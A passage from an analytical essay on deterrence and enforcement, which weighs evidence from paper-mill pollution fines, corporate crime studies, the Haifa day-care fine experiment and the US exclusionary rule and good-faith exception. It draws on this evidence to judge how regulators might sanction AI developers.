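Becker wanted society to minimise the combined cost of the harm from offences, of catching offenders and of punishing them, even if that meant some offences were not prevented. In a later lecture, he added that the state should also consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. In his framework, fines cost society little because one party gains what the other loses, while prison costs society money and leaves nobody richer. Withdrawing a model falls in between, since customers who did nothing wrong lose a product they were using.

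A clear rule reduces the danger of overdeterrence. A developer can easily prove that it published a report by the launch date, but it will find it much harder to prove that it tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. A heavy fine for weak elicitation is therefore more likely to punish a company that complied.

### What happened when regulators fined paper mills

The closest thing to a test on AI developers is a computer simulation, and it does not measure the effect of sanctions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six invented developers, their customers and funders, and a regulator that can investigate and sanction the developers. Every reported run uses the same regulator, so the results cannot show what a tougher one would achieve. In the runs that follow fixed rules, the researchers programmed each developer to move two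 percentage points of its budget from research to safety for each recent intervention against it, up to a total of six points. A simulation can reveal surprising consequences of such assumptions and suggest what to look for in real markets, but it cannot show that real developers would respond as assumed.

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting how much of two common pollutants it could release, and had to report its releases every month. The mills broke their limits 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000.

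These few, modest fines seem to have had a large effect. In the year after a regulator fined a mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all mills in that state. In the second year the estimated reduction was about 27%, though that could be due to chance. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward infer that managers watch what happens to neighbouring mills and revise their view of how strict the regulator is.

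In the formula, a fine raises the p that every company in the state expects. A study of the fined mill alone would have missed most of the benefit. Formal warnings and orders without a financial penalty had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on their neighbours. An additional inspection helped, but much less than an additional fine.

The size of the fine seems to have mattered less than its existence. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%, so a regulator that raised its fines by 10% could expect only about 1% fewer violations. The estimate is rough at best, because most of the variation in their data is between years with a fine and years without one, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

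Recovery from a bad spell, which a mill would have made even without a fine, probably does not explain the result. Bad spells in the data faded within about three months, and regulators took more than five months on average to impose a fine after a violation. Shimshack and Ward also found no signs that mills falsified their reports, since reported violation rates were much the same whether or not an inspector was present.

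The accuracy of those reports is the main reason to be cautious about applying the result to AI. A mill checks its discharge against a numerical limit in its permit, and employees who falsify the measurement can go to prison. A developer that cuts corners in an evaluation, however, may leave no record that an outsider would recognise as a violation. The mills also had less to gain from breaking the rules. Fines averaging $48,000 could hardly have deterred them if each violation had been worth $100 million.

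Still, the finding suggests that the first fine on an AI developer could change how other developers behave, because it would show them that the authority is willing to act, which none of them can know today. If the effect fades as it did among the mills, the authority would have to act again within a year or two to keep its reputation.

Large companies may also need stronger enforcement than small ones. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections, and more to other enforcement actions, than other mills did. The leading AI developers are large firms, so inspections alone may not be enough.

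### Do penalties work on companies in general?

Research on other kinds of corporate crime is less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) averaged results from studies of offences ranging from price-fixing to breaches of workplace safety rules. Across ten results that compared companies at a single point in time, the average correlation between punitive sanctions and fewer offences was 0.083, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.18, so sanctions may have had no effect. In two results that followed companies over time, sanctions went with slightly more offences, though chance could explain that too.

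Combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties, did a little better. Six results gave an average correlation of 0.114, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.22. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later article by much of the same team, drew on 80 results from 58 studies and reached a similar conclusion. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single approach that significantly reduced company offending, but mixtures of approaches did so more consistently. The article recommends regular inspections, some education and cooperation with the industry, and a variety of interventions.

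That recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The average correlation for combined measures (0.114) is barely higher than the one for punitive sanctions alone (0.083), and the two ranges overlap almost completely. Although only one of these averages is statistically significant, the data do not show that combined measures work better than punitive sanctions alone. Even the higher correlation would account for little more than 1% of the differences in offending between companies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues and high confidence in the one by Simpson and colleagues, who drew more cautious conclusions.

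Punishment may have seemed much less effective in the wider research than fines did on paper mills partly because authorities punish the worst offenders. A snapshot of many companies will then show heavy penalties alongside frequent violations, even if each penalty does some good. For example, in Shimshack and Ward's simplest analysis of the mill data, mills that had received formal warnings later committed more violations than others. Once Shimshack and Ward accounted for some mills being persistently worse, the link was no longer statistically significant.

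The averages are also weak partly because many studies measured only how the punished company responded, which would miss the effect on its neighbours. They are therefore poor evidence that penalties fail, but they are a reason not to predict confidently that a fine will work just because a law provides for one.

### When a fine makes things worse

Fines can even increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, ran an experiment in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents often collected their children after the four o'clock closing time. They counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and not at the other four. Parents who were at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time.

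Late arrivals by parents at the six centres rose from an average of eight a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but the weekly average stayed high, at about 19 over the last four weeks. Late arrivals did not change noticeably at the other four centres.

The simple formula cannot explain this, because adding a cost should never make lateness more attractive. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence of being late was $2.70. Before the fine, the contract did not specify what would happen to a parent who was often late, and parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Removing the fine did not bring back that uncertainty. Another common explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty once they were paying for the extra time.

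The finding is well known but uncertain. It comes from ten centres in one city, and *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, failed to reproduce it in online surveys that described the same situation and asked people how often they would be late. Fines reduced the expected lateness, and people's moral view of it did not shift as the original explanation implied. People may not act as they predict in a survey, so this does not refute the experiment, but it does suggest that the effect depends on the circumstances. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

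A small fine for AI developers could carry the same risk. Before SB 53, a company that broke its safety framework could not be sure whether a scandal, a lawsuit or a much stricter law would follow. A company might now conclude that breaking a promise costs $1 million. But the fine did not replace those other consequences, as California's suit against OpenAI under older laws shows, so a developer that budgets $1 million for a broken promise may be badly underestimating the cost.

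## Did excluding unlawfully obtained evidence make police search more lawfully?

Refusing to count a developer's flawed test results has a precedent in the exclusionary rule, which American criminal courts have applied for more than a century. Under the rule, prosecutors generally cannot prove guilt with evidence that police found in an unconstitutional search. The rule almost certainly changed how some police departments trained their officers and how often they applied for warrants. Whether searches became more lawful is harder to establish, and nobody has measured by how much.

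### From Weeks to Mapp

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but it does not say what should happen after police carry one out. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using unlawfully seized evidence, a ban known as the exclusionary rule. State courts could still decide for themselves whether to admit such evidence, even after the Court held in 1949 that the amendment also bound state and local police. *Mapp v. Ohio* imposed the rule on every state in 1961, when 24 states still admitted the evidence.

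California had adopted the rule on its own in 1955. Kamisar, in *In Defense of the Search and Seizure Exclusionary Rule*, recounts that Los Angeles officers had testified openly to installing illegal listening devices in defendants' homes and to entering buildings by breaking windows and kicking in doors. Roger Traynor, the judge who wrote the California decision, had defended the use of such evidence 13 years earlier. He changed his mind because other remedies had "completely failed" to make officers obey the constitution. The usual explanation for that failure, given by Oaks (1970) in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, is that prosecutors rarely charged police officers and juries were unwilling to award much money to a suspected criminal who sued one.

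Courts have given two reasons for excluding unlawfully obtained evidence. One is to protect their own integrity. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it better for some criminals to escape than for the government to play an ignoble part, and Justice Louis Brandeis warned that a government that breaks the law teaches people to despise the law. The other is to deter police, who have less reason to search unlawfully if they cannot use what they find.

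Courts now justify excluding evidence as a way to deter unlawful searches. The Supreme Court refused to reopen old convictions after *Mapp*, for instance, because freeing those prisoners could not deter searches that police had already made. *The Roberts Court and the Future of the Exclusionary Rule* (Bandes, 2009) describes how the Court later asked only whether exclusion would change police behaviour. The public may view exclusion differently. In experiments reported in *Dirty Hands or Deterrence?* (Bilz, 2012), people decided whether to exclude evidence from an unlawful search. Their decisions depended on whether the officer had a bad motive, but not on whether the officer could be punished through a lawsuit or a review board instead.

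Whether the exclusionary rule succeeds depends on its purpose. If it is meant to protect the integrity of the courts, it succeeds whenever a judge excludes unlawfully obtained evidence, but as a deterrent it succeeds only if police then change how they search.

### How a lost case should reach the officer

Suppose an officer searches a man unlawfully and finds drugs. The man's lawyer files a motion to suppress, which asks the judge to exclude the drugs from the trial. If the judge agrees, the prosecutor loses the evidence and probably the case. Somebody in the police department suffers for the loss, and officers there search more carefully in future.

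Many searches never reach court. Police may search people to take guns off the street, to disrupt illegal gambling or to harass them, and an innocent person they search never has a trial at which to object. Arrests can serve similar purposes. In one jurisdiction that Oaks cites, prosecutors charged only 75 of 3,000 women arrested for prostitution. Even at a trial, defendants generally cannot object to an unlawful search of somebody else, and judges admit some unlawfully obtained evidence, for instance when officers reasonably relied on a faulty warrant.

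The last step is also weak. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained in 1971 that the rule imposes no direct sanction on the officer who made the search (Canon 1974, *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*). The prosecutor loses the case but has little control over the police. The officer's salary stays the same whether or not the evidence is excluded, and the officer may not hear why the judge excluded it.

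Dripps (2010), in *The 'New' Exclusionary Rule Debate*, accepts that individual officers bear little of the cost and argues that the rule works mainly through their managers. A police chief who wants convictions has a reason to train officers in the law and to discipline those who keep losing evidence. In a simplified version of his model, the chief will want officers to make a search when:

N + (1 − x)E > C

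Here E is the value of the evidence at trial, and x is the chance that a judge will exclude it. N is whatever else the police gain, such as the removal of a gun. C is what the police lose by searching, including time for other work and any damages the department might have to pay.

Excluding unlawfully obtained evidence only takes away what police gained from the search, but it can still deter them because they also lose the time they spent. A department could have used those hours on a case it would have won.

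Suppose the evidence is worth 100, the search uses resources worth 30, and its other gains are worth 10. A lawful search brings in 110, so it is worthwhile. A search with a 90% chance of exclusion brings in only 20, which is less than it uses. But if taking a gun off the street is worth 40 to the chief, the search is worthwhile even when exclusion is certain. The rule, which Dripps calls "less a penalty for police illegality than a bounty for legality", should therefore discourage unlawful searches that police make to win at trial, but do little about the rest.

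### What changed after 1961

The police supplied some of the best evidence that *Mapp* mattered. Michael Murphy, then New York's police commissioner, recalled that the department had to retrain everyone from top administrators to foot patrolmen. One of his deputies explained that before *Mapp* "nobody bothered to take out search warrants" because the state's courts admitted the evidence anyway. Kamisar reasonably infers that the older remedies, such as lawsuits and internal discipline, had hardly influenced the police. The Fourth Amendment had applied to New York's officers since 1949, but their department began to take it seriously only when it stood to lose cases.

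The number of search warrants also rose soon after *Mapp*. An officer applying for a warrant must explain the reasons for the search to a judge beforehand. The political scientist Michael Ban, whose work Canon summarises, found that Boston issued about 100 search warrants a year before *Mapp* and nearly 1,000 by 1963. Cincinnati went from almost none to about 100. These figures do not measure how many searches police continued to make without a warrant, or how many of those were unlawful.

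Oaks looked for effects on policing in Cincinnati, because its police kept unusually thorough records and Ohio had no exclusionary rule before *Mapp*. He compared the five years before the decision with the six years after it and found no visible effect on arrests or convictions for drug and weapons offences. Gambling convictions fell from an average of 771 a year to 308, but gambling raids had already been falling since 1959, two years before the decision.

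Oaks also checked how much stolen property the police recovered, because officers in several cities had told him that they often had to break the search rules to get it back. Cincinnati's recovery rate did not drop after *Mapp*. Over the next six years it was about the same as the rate in Toronto, where courts still admitted unlawfully obtained evidence. But Cincinnati's rate fell slightly every year from 1963 while Toronto's rose, and he acknowledged that this might be a slow effect of the rule.

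Oaks concluded that his data gave little support to the idea that the exclusionary rule deters unlawful searches, but did not show that it fails to deter them. That conclusion is fair, because his measures were too remote from the question. Police who learn to search lawfully may arrest as many people as before, so unchanged arrest numbers could mean that police ignored *Mapp* or that they obeyed it. Oaks went further in a closing argument, however, and recommended replacing the rule with a better right to sue.

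Cincinnati, the source of the main before-and-after figures in the most influential study of the rule's effect, may also have barely applied the rule. Ban concluded from court records and interviews that compliance was spotty in Boston but almost non-existent in Cincinnati, where a tight political machine ran the police and the courts and could disregard the Supreme Court.

In 1963, Stuart Nagel compared states that *Mapp* had forced to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence with states that already did so. He surveyed police chiefs, prosecutors, judges, defence lawyers and civil liberties officials in every state. In the states that had to change, 75% of respondents thought police had become more careful to search legally since 1960, compared with 57% in the other states. Respondents in the states that had to change were also more likely to think police searches had become less effective (43%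 compared with 9%). These differences would be expected if the rule deterred some searches. But only 113 people replied, and the survey measured their opinions rather than police conduct.

### Counting motions in Chicago

Illinois had adopted the exclusionary rule long before 1950, so Chicago shows how police searched after the rule had been in place for years. Many of their searches still appear to have been unlawful. In 1950, judges in one branch of the city's court excluded the evidence against 76% of gambling defendants, and none of those cases ended in a conviction. Oaks found that the share was still 45% on a sample of days in 1969. For drug defendants, the share had risen from 19% to 33%.

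Police who badly wanted those convictions would presumably have learned to search properly. The law students who collected the 1950 figures suspected that officers raided gambling dens to harass the owners and did not much care what happened in court. They thought the rule might still restrain police in serious cases, where a conviction mattered. Dripps's model predicts this pattern.

Spiotto (1973), in *Search and Seizure*, argued that if the exclusionary rule were deterring the police, motions to suppress evidence in Chicago should have become rarer during the 1960s, but they became more common. This argument assumes that defence lawyers and prosecutors behaved the same way throughout. A lawyer who sees colleagues winning motions will file more of them, even if the police have improved.

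After allowing for the number of arrests, Chicago had about two and a half times as many motions to suppress evidence as Washington, D.C. Washington's prosecutors reviewed cases before they reached a judge and dropped some that involved unlawfully obtained evidence, while Chicago's prosecutors hardly screened cases. A city can therefore have few motions either because its police search lawfully or because its prosecutors drop cases in which they didn't.

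### Did police obey the rule or learn what to say?

An officer can also avoid losing evidence by lying about the search. The officer can testify to picking up a bag of drugs that the suspect dropped, which doesn't require searching anyone. Such accounts, which lawyers call "dropsy" testimony, became much more common in New York after *Mapp*.

Law students at Columbia University compared arrests for minor drug offences in the city during six months before *Mapp* with those in the same six months a year later. Oaks reproduces their figures. Arrests by the police department's Narcotics Bureau fell by half, from 1,468 to 726. Its officers reported finding the drugs hidden on the suspect in 35% of arrests before *Mapp* and in only 3% afterwards. The share in which they reported that the suspect had dropped or thrown the drugs rose from 17% to 43%.

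Those percentages make the lying look worse than it probably was, because the total number of arrests had fallen. Arrests with drugs hidden on the suspect fell from roughly 514 to 22, while dropsy arrests rose from roughly 250 to 312. If officers had kept searching as before and only changed their stories, dropsy arrests should have risen by several hundred. The bureau seems to have given up many of its old searches and perhaps lied about some of those it continued.

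The change among uniformed officers looks more suspicious. They made about as many drug arrests as before, but the share in which the suspect had dropped the drugs or held them in plain sight rose from 28% to 40%. The students concluded that uniformed officers were inventing grounds for arrest, and two judges and two prosecutors they interviewed also believed that police were fabricating evidence. Some police and prosecutors gave Oaks an innocent explanation: officers had learned to rush at suspects to make them panic and throw the drugs away. That might explain part of the change, but several New Yorkers who knew the courts well disagreed. Canon reports that Martin Garbus, a lawyer in the city, wrote that police respected the rule for a while and then "made a great discovery—lying".

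Orfield (1987) interviewed 26 Chicago narcotics officers for *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*. He later interviewed 13 judges, 11 prosecutors and 14 public defenders in the city, who left little doubt that police perjury was widespread and that judges often tolerated it. Yet they also believed that the exclusionary rule had greatly improved police behaviour and that courts should keep it. Kamisar relies on these interviews to argue that an imperfect rule is better than none, since even an officer who sometimes lies now has to think about the Fourth Amendment.

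The interviews are good evidence that the threat of exclusion reached police officers and judges, which Burger had doubted, but weaker evidence of how much it changed their behavior. Both groups were small and came from one city, and people may overestimate the influence of a rule they work with every day. Illinois had also had the rule for decades, so few of the people Orfield interviewed could have seen how Chicago's police worked without it.

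Orfield also warned that penalising officers personally would encourage them to lie. Officers have more to protect when they could lose their savings or their jobs than when they could only lose a case. The perjury in New York and Chicago may therefore reflect a problem with any serious penalty that depends on the offender's own account of what happened, more than a problem specific to exclusion.

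### Did crime rise because police searched less?

In *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, Raymond Atkins and Rubin compared the 24 states that *Mapp* forced to adopt the exclusionary rule with the 24 that already had it. National trends should have affected both groups, so if crime rose faster in the first group after 1961, the rule might be the reason. Atkins and Rubin expected a rise because police who could no longer use the evidence from some searches would turn to methods they considered less effective.

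By their published estimates, as Dripps quotes them, *Mapp* raised assault by 18%, robbery by 7.7%, burglary by 6.3%, car theft by 4.4% and larceny by 3.9%. A summary of the study on the website of the Independent Institute, where Rubin is a fellow, gives 30% for assault, so at least the largest estimate is unstable. Smaller cities accounted for most of the effect.

The comparison is better designed than a before-and-after study of one city, and if the estimates are right, they imply that police changed their behavior. But Atkins and Rubin measured crimes rather than searches, so their figures cannot show whether police gave up unlawful searches, as the Court intended, or lawful ones that they feared a judge might wrongly rule unlawful.

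Dripps doubts that *Mapp* caused the rise in crime. The states that had resisted the rule were not a random half of the country. They may have been keener on law and order and quicker to move officers onto drug cases in the 1960s, which would have left fewer officers for theft and assault. Crime fell in the states that had adopted the rule voluntarily, and Atkins and Rubin suggested that those states were already different. They may be right, but the same kind of difference could explain the rise in the states that had resisted.

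The estimate for assault is also odd. Assault cases depend mostly on witnesses, and Oaks found that they rarely involve a motion to suppress. Yet assault rose more than any other crime in the study. Perhaps police who searched fewer people also found fewer weapons, and more fights turned violent. This explanation would need evidence that police searched fewer people for weapons in those states and years.

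Dripps proposes another test of whether the rule and the threat of lawsuits together deter police from making lawful searches. Officers usually need "probable cause" to search for evidence, which he takes to mean roughly a 50% chance of finding it. If they feared that a judge would mistakenly rule a lawful search unlawful, they would search only when they were nearly certain of finding evidence, and they would find it far more than half the time.

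Searches with a warrant succeed more often than that. In six of the seven cities in one study, police found at least some of what they were looking for in 74% to 89% of these searches, and a later study of drug warrants in San Diego found a success rate of 65%. Dripps thinks warrant searches succeed more often because warrants take time to obtain, so officers apply only when they have a strong case. In Maryland, state police who searched cars without a warrant or the driver's consent found something about 48% of the time. The rate was about 10% excluding personal-use amounts of marijuana, and officers may not have reported some fruitless searches. Police who search cars with so little success are not being too cautious. However, these figures come from decades after *Mapp*, so they cannot show how nervous police were in 1962.

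### How many cases do prosecutors lose?

Murderers hardly ever go free because an officer made a mistake, though critics of the exclusionary rule often picture this. Thomas Davies reviewed five years of California data and found that prosecutors had rejected 8 of about 12,000 homicide arrests and 13 of more than 14,000 rape arrests because of an unlawful search. Peter Nardulli studied about 7,500 cases in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and according to Kamisar, none of the successful motions to exclude evidence involved murder, rape or robbery.

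Federal prosecutors also lost few cases because of the exclusionary rule. *Is the Evidence in on the Exclusionary Rule?* (Geller, 1981) reports findings from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. Unlawful searches accounted for 0.4% of the cases federal prosecutors declined and about 0.7% of those dismissed after prosecution began. In another study, judges excluded evidence in slightly under 5% of prosecutions that followed a search with a warrant. Prosecutors won most of those cases anyway, so the rule prevented a conviction in at most 1.4% of the prosecutions studied, Bandes notes.

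Drug cases are the exception. Davies estimated that California lost about 7.1% of its drug arrests to unlawful searches, at all stages combined. Drug possession is hard to prove without the drugs, whereas a robbery usually has a victim who can testify.

Supporters of the rule persuasively cite the low figures as evidence that it does little harm. Some of that harm isn't due to the rule, since police who obeyed the Fourth Amendment would often never have found the evidence. But the figures don't show whether the rule deters police from searching unlawfully.

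The share of cases lost to unlawful searches does not by itself show whether the exclusionary rule works. A city might lose only 1% of its cases because the police have learned the law and follow it, or because they search whom they like, lie about it in court and seldom get caught. A high rate would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that police ignore the rule, as they seem to have done in Chicago's gambling dens, or that judges have become stricter with police who are behaving better than before.

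The rarity of lost murder cases is ambiguous in the same way. Orfield's interviews suggested that officers take more care when they badly want a conviction, which would mean the rule works best where the stakes are highest. They also suggested that judges feel pressure to admit the evidence in notorious cases and often find a way to do it. If officers know this, the threat of exclusion is weakest in the cases they care about most.

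### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of *Mapp* requires knowing how many unlawful searches police made before 1961 and how many they would have made afterwards without the decision. Geller points out that nobody had measured police searches directly before the decision, so the first number is unknown. Arrests, warrants, motions and crime rates are only indirect measures. Police generally kept no record of searches that found nothing, including searches of innocent people's homes, which the Fourth Amendment exists to protect.

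The second number is missing because *Mapp* applied to every state at once. Before 1961, a researcher with good data could have compared police in states with and without the rule. Since then, every state has had it, and a foreign city such as Toronto differs from an American one in too many other ways to be a good comparison. Geller suggested that if the country reconsidered the rule, some jurisdictions could keep it while others changed it, so that researchers could compare what their police did. Such a trial would be convincing only if observers went out with officers to count the searches that never reach a court.

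## What happened when courts excused honest mistakes?

Since 1984, the Supreme Court has let prosecutors use evidence from many unconstitutional searches if the police made, or relied on, an honest mistake. Researchers have also used these exceptions to study how much the exclusionary rule affects police. They found little sign that officers or judges became careless about warrants, although the most detailed study compared only warrants from just before and just after the change. However, courts now often excuse mistakes, and in about three in ten of those cases they don't decide whether the search was lawful.

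### From a faulty warrant to an unlawful stop

The first of these cases began with an informant's tip about drug sales in California. Police got a search warrant from a judge and found drugs, but another judge later ruled that the warrant application had not given enough reason for a search. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use the evidence anyway. It reasoned that excluding the evidence would not improve police conduct, because the officers had done what the law requires by going to a judge. It also reasoned that exclusion would not make judges more careful, because they have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds.

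This became known as the good-faith exception. It applies only if a reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant, so an officer's sincerity is not enough. Officers lose the protection if they were dishonest or reckless when applying for the warrant, or if the judge completely abandoned neutrality.

In *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, Tokson and Gentithes (2025) trace how the Court extended this reasoning to other people's mistakes. In 1987 it excused officers who relied on an unconstitutional state law, and in 1995 it excused an officer who relied on a warrant that a court clerk had failed to remove from the records.

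In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the police themselves made the mistake. An officer asked a neighbouring county whether it had a warrant for Bennie Herring, and a police clerk there found one in her database. The officer stopped Herring's car, arrested him and found drugs and a gun. By then the clerk had discovered that the warrant was no longer valid and that the database was months out of date. Five of the nine justices admitted the evidence because one bad record did not meet their standard for excluding it. In their view, courts should exclude evidence only when police break the rules deliberately, recklessly or through gross negligence, or sometimes when carelessness is "recurring or systemic".

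In *Davis v. United States* (2011), officers arrested a driver and a passenger, handcuffed them, put them in separate patrol cars and then searched the empty car. The police made no mistake, because courts allowed such searches at the time. The Supreme Court ruled these searches unconstitutional while Davis's appeal was pending, but it still admitted the evidence because excluding it would have deterred only "conscientious police work".

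In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), the officer himself broke the law by stopping Edward Strieff without enough reason to suspect him. He had been watching a house after an anonymous tip about drug dealing, and he stopped Strieff after seeing him leave it. He then learned that Strieff had an outstanding warrant for a traffic offence, arrested him and found methamphetamine. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, held that the warrant broke the link between the unlawful stop and the drugs. This doctrine is older than good faith, but it also depends partly on how much the officer was to blame, and Thomas called him at most negligent.

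Justice Elena Kagan replied that the decision gives officers a reason to stop people unlawfully, since many of those people will turn out to have warrants. Utah's database alone listed more than 180,000 warrants for minor offences.

### Can a penalty prevent an honest mistake?

The Court assumes that people cannot avoid a mistake they do not know they are making, so penalizing it achieves nothing. That is persuasive in *Davis*, where the officers could have avoided the error only by predicting a future ruling, but much less so in *Herring*. The clerk in *Herring* did not know that her record was wrong, but her department could have checked its records. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the law holds people liable for negligence so that they will take more care.

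Suppose that errors in a police department's database cause 20 unlawful arrests a year, and that the department would pay $5,000 to avoid losing the evidence from each one. If courts exclude that evidence, a regular check that catches every error is worth $100,000 a year to the department, well above its cost of $40,000. If courts admit the evidence anyway, the check saves the department nothing, and a police chief with a tight budget has little reason to keep it.

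The majority in *Herring* conceded that excluding the evidence might deter some carelessness, but thought the benefit too small to justify letting a guilty person escape conviction. The justices therefore disagreed mainly about how much crime-fighting to give up for better record-keeping, and neither side could measure either.

*Leon* also rested on a guess about how police would behave. Its critics argued that police who risked losing evidence would check their warrants for errors and avoid lenient judges. The majority called this speculative. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority, admitted that the majority's predictions were untested too, and wrote that the Court would have to reconsider the decision if police compliance changed materially.

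Research had already given some reason to doubt that a judge's approval could replace the threat of excluding evidence. *Acting in Good Faith*, by Uchida, Bynum and colleagues, cites research by the National Center for State Courts on how judges reviewed warrant applications. The median review took two minutes and 12 seconds, and 11.4% of the judges saw their role as merely formally approving what the police wanted.

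### What police did after *Leon*

Uchida and colleagues tried to answer Blackmun's question in seven cities, which they gave pseudonyms. They examined every search warrant application from January to March 1984, a few months before the ruling, and from the same months in 1985. They followed these 2,115 applications through the courts and interviewed 187 police officers, prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers. They also phoned police and prosecutors in 30 other cities.

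If the critics were right, police should have put less work into their applications, for example by checking informants' stories less often, but the amount of checking barely changed. The number of warrants rose by 50% in Border City, where police had recently created new street teams to investigate drugs, and by 40% in Plains City, where *Leon* did not apply. Detectives in every city knew which judges were easy to persuade, but the researchers could not tell whether detectives now went to those judges more often. Overall, the researchers concluded that the ruling had changed very little.

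*Leon* did not apply everywhere because state courts could keep a stricter rule under their own constitutions. By 1988, the highest courts of 14 states appeared to have adopted the exception, while courts in five had rejected it. These differences might have let researchers compare states, which they could not do after *Mapp* required all states at once to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence. But of the seven cities, only Border City and Hill City were in a state that had adopted *Leon*, and both were in the same state.

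Those two cities were also poor places to look for an effect. In the 1984 sample, before the ruling, 30 defendants there asked a judge to exclude evidence and none succeeded, so an exception that let police keep evidence could change little. Across all seven cities, 7 of 151 such defendants succeeded in the 1984 sample and 6 of 144 in the 1985 sample. The study therefore shows that excusing mistakes made little difference where judges hardly ever penalised them, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen where the penalty was common.

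The second set of applications also began only about six months after the ruling. Roughly a third of the police in the telephone survey were still relatively unfamiliar with it. A looser rule might take years to affect how departments train recruits or how much time supervisors spend checking applications, and the study would have missed such delayed effects. The Supreme Court had also relaxed the standard for issuing warrants in 1983, so it is hard to attribute any small change to *Leon*.

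Uchida and colleagues acknowledge these problems, and they continued interviewing into the summer of 1986 to catch slower changes. The one shift in attitudes they found was among prosecutors, some of whom said they were now more confident about accepting cases they would previously have declined. If that confidence lasted, police would eventually learn that weaker applications could still lead to convictions.

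### Did judges stop checking?

Justice William Brennan, who dissented in *Leon*, predicted that judges would take less care over warrants once nobody was likely to review their decisions, while the majority thought they might take more. Almost 30 years later, *In the Absence of Scrutiny* (Gulati, Knight and Levi, 2013) examined which side was right.

The study's original plan was to check whether more searches came up empty after *Leon*, as they should have if judges had begun approving weak applications. Police must report to the court what they found in each search, but the reports were too vague to use. More than 90% of the searches found something, but that could mean a kilo of cocaine or a soil sample from the scene of a suspected arson. Also, only one of the three court districts had any records from before *Leon*.

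The researchers instead interviewed 30 judges in two southern states, 27 of whom had served as federal magistrate judges, the junior judges who review most federal warrant applications. They found no sign that scrutiny had fallen or risen. The judges said they read the applications themselves rather than leaving them to their clerks, and that nearly all the applications easily met the legal standard. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also struggled to think of any effect of *Leon*.

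One likely reason is that a federal prosecutor vets each application before a judge sees it. Prosecutors want evidence strong enough to win the case, so they already have reason to send back a weak application. The threat of exclusion may therefore have mattered little. The same exception could do more harm where police go straight to a judge, as they did in one of the seven cities in the earlier study.

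The interviews are weak evidence of what changed in 1984. They took place between 2011 and 2013, when few of the judges could have compared the periods before and after the change from experience. A judge is also unlikely to admit to approving warrants without reading them properly. Most of the judges paid no attention to what the searches found, and one said that returns, the reports police file afterwards, "do not matter" as a legal question. These judges would have had no easy way to notice if their decisions had got worse.

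### How often courts use the exception

The Court expected the errors it excused to be unusual. Tokson and Gentithes tested this in the first large study of the good-faith exception in practice. They gathered every available American judgment from July 2015, July 2018 and July 2021 that mentioned the Fourth Amendment or a motion to suppress evidence. In 1,161 of these 5,531 cases, the court ruled on whether to exclude evidence under the Fourth Amendment.

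Courts applied the exception in 147 of the 1,161 cases, or 12.7%. Federal courts applied it in 21.7% of their cases and state courts applied it in 4%, perhaps partly because some states reject the exception under their own constitutions. In more than three-quarters of the 147 cases, the police had relied on a warrant. Statutes accounted for 15 cases, earlier court decisions for 12, and administrative errors like the one in *Herring* for five.

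These figures do not measure how many unlawful searches courts excuse. Some defence lawyers no longer file motions that the exception would defeat, so the true effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a judge may find a search lawful and add that the evidence would be admissible anyway, which would count as a use of the exception even though it did not affect the outcome.

More worryingly, in 44 of the 147 cases the judge applied the exception without ruling on whether the search was constitutional. Federal appeals courts did this in more than half of their 21 good-faith cases, while the trial courts below them did so in about a fifth of theirs. Appeals courts set binding rules for future cases, so when they skip the question, police can keep using a doubtful method and claim again that nobody has told them it is unlawful.

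Courts are especially tempted to excuse honest mistakes when the technology is new. Police used to obtain mobile phone location records without a warrant, often relying on a 1986 law written with early email in mind. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that they generally needed a warrant. Over the next 33 months, courts applied that decision in 399 cases and resolved 155 of them (39%) through the good-faith exception. In most of those 155 cases, the federal appeals court for the area had not approved the practice beforehand.

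Courts also excused police mistakes about GPS tracking. In the early 1980s the Supreme Court had allowed police to follow a car with a simple radio beeper, which an officer nearby had to monitor. Police later attached GPS devices to suspects' cars without a valid warrant, and the Court ruled in 2012 that this was a search. But eight federal appeals courts excused officers who had relied on the beeper cases, even though GPS devices could track a car for much longer with much less effort.

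Tokson and Gentithes argue that police therefore gain by using a new method as widely as possible before a court forbids it, because they can keep whatever they collect in the meantime. The logic is sound, but their data describe judges' decisions and do not show that police act this way. They note that courts excused reliance on statutes in no cases in July 2015, 11 in July 2018 and four in July 2021, which fits their theory. But the Court decided *Carpenter* only days before July 2018, so that month's count may reflect a surge in cases about phone records.

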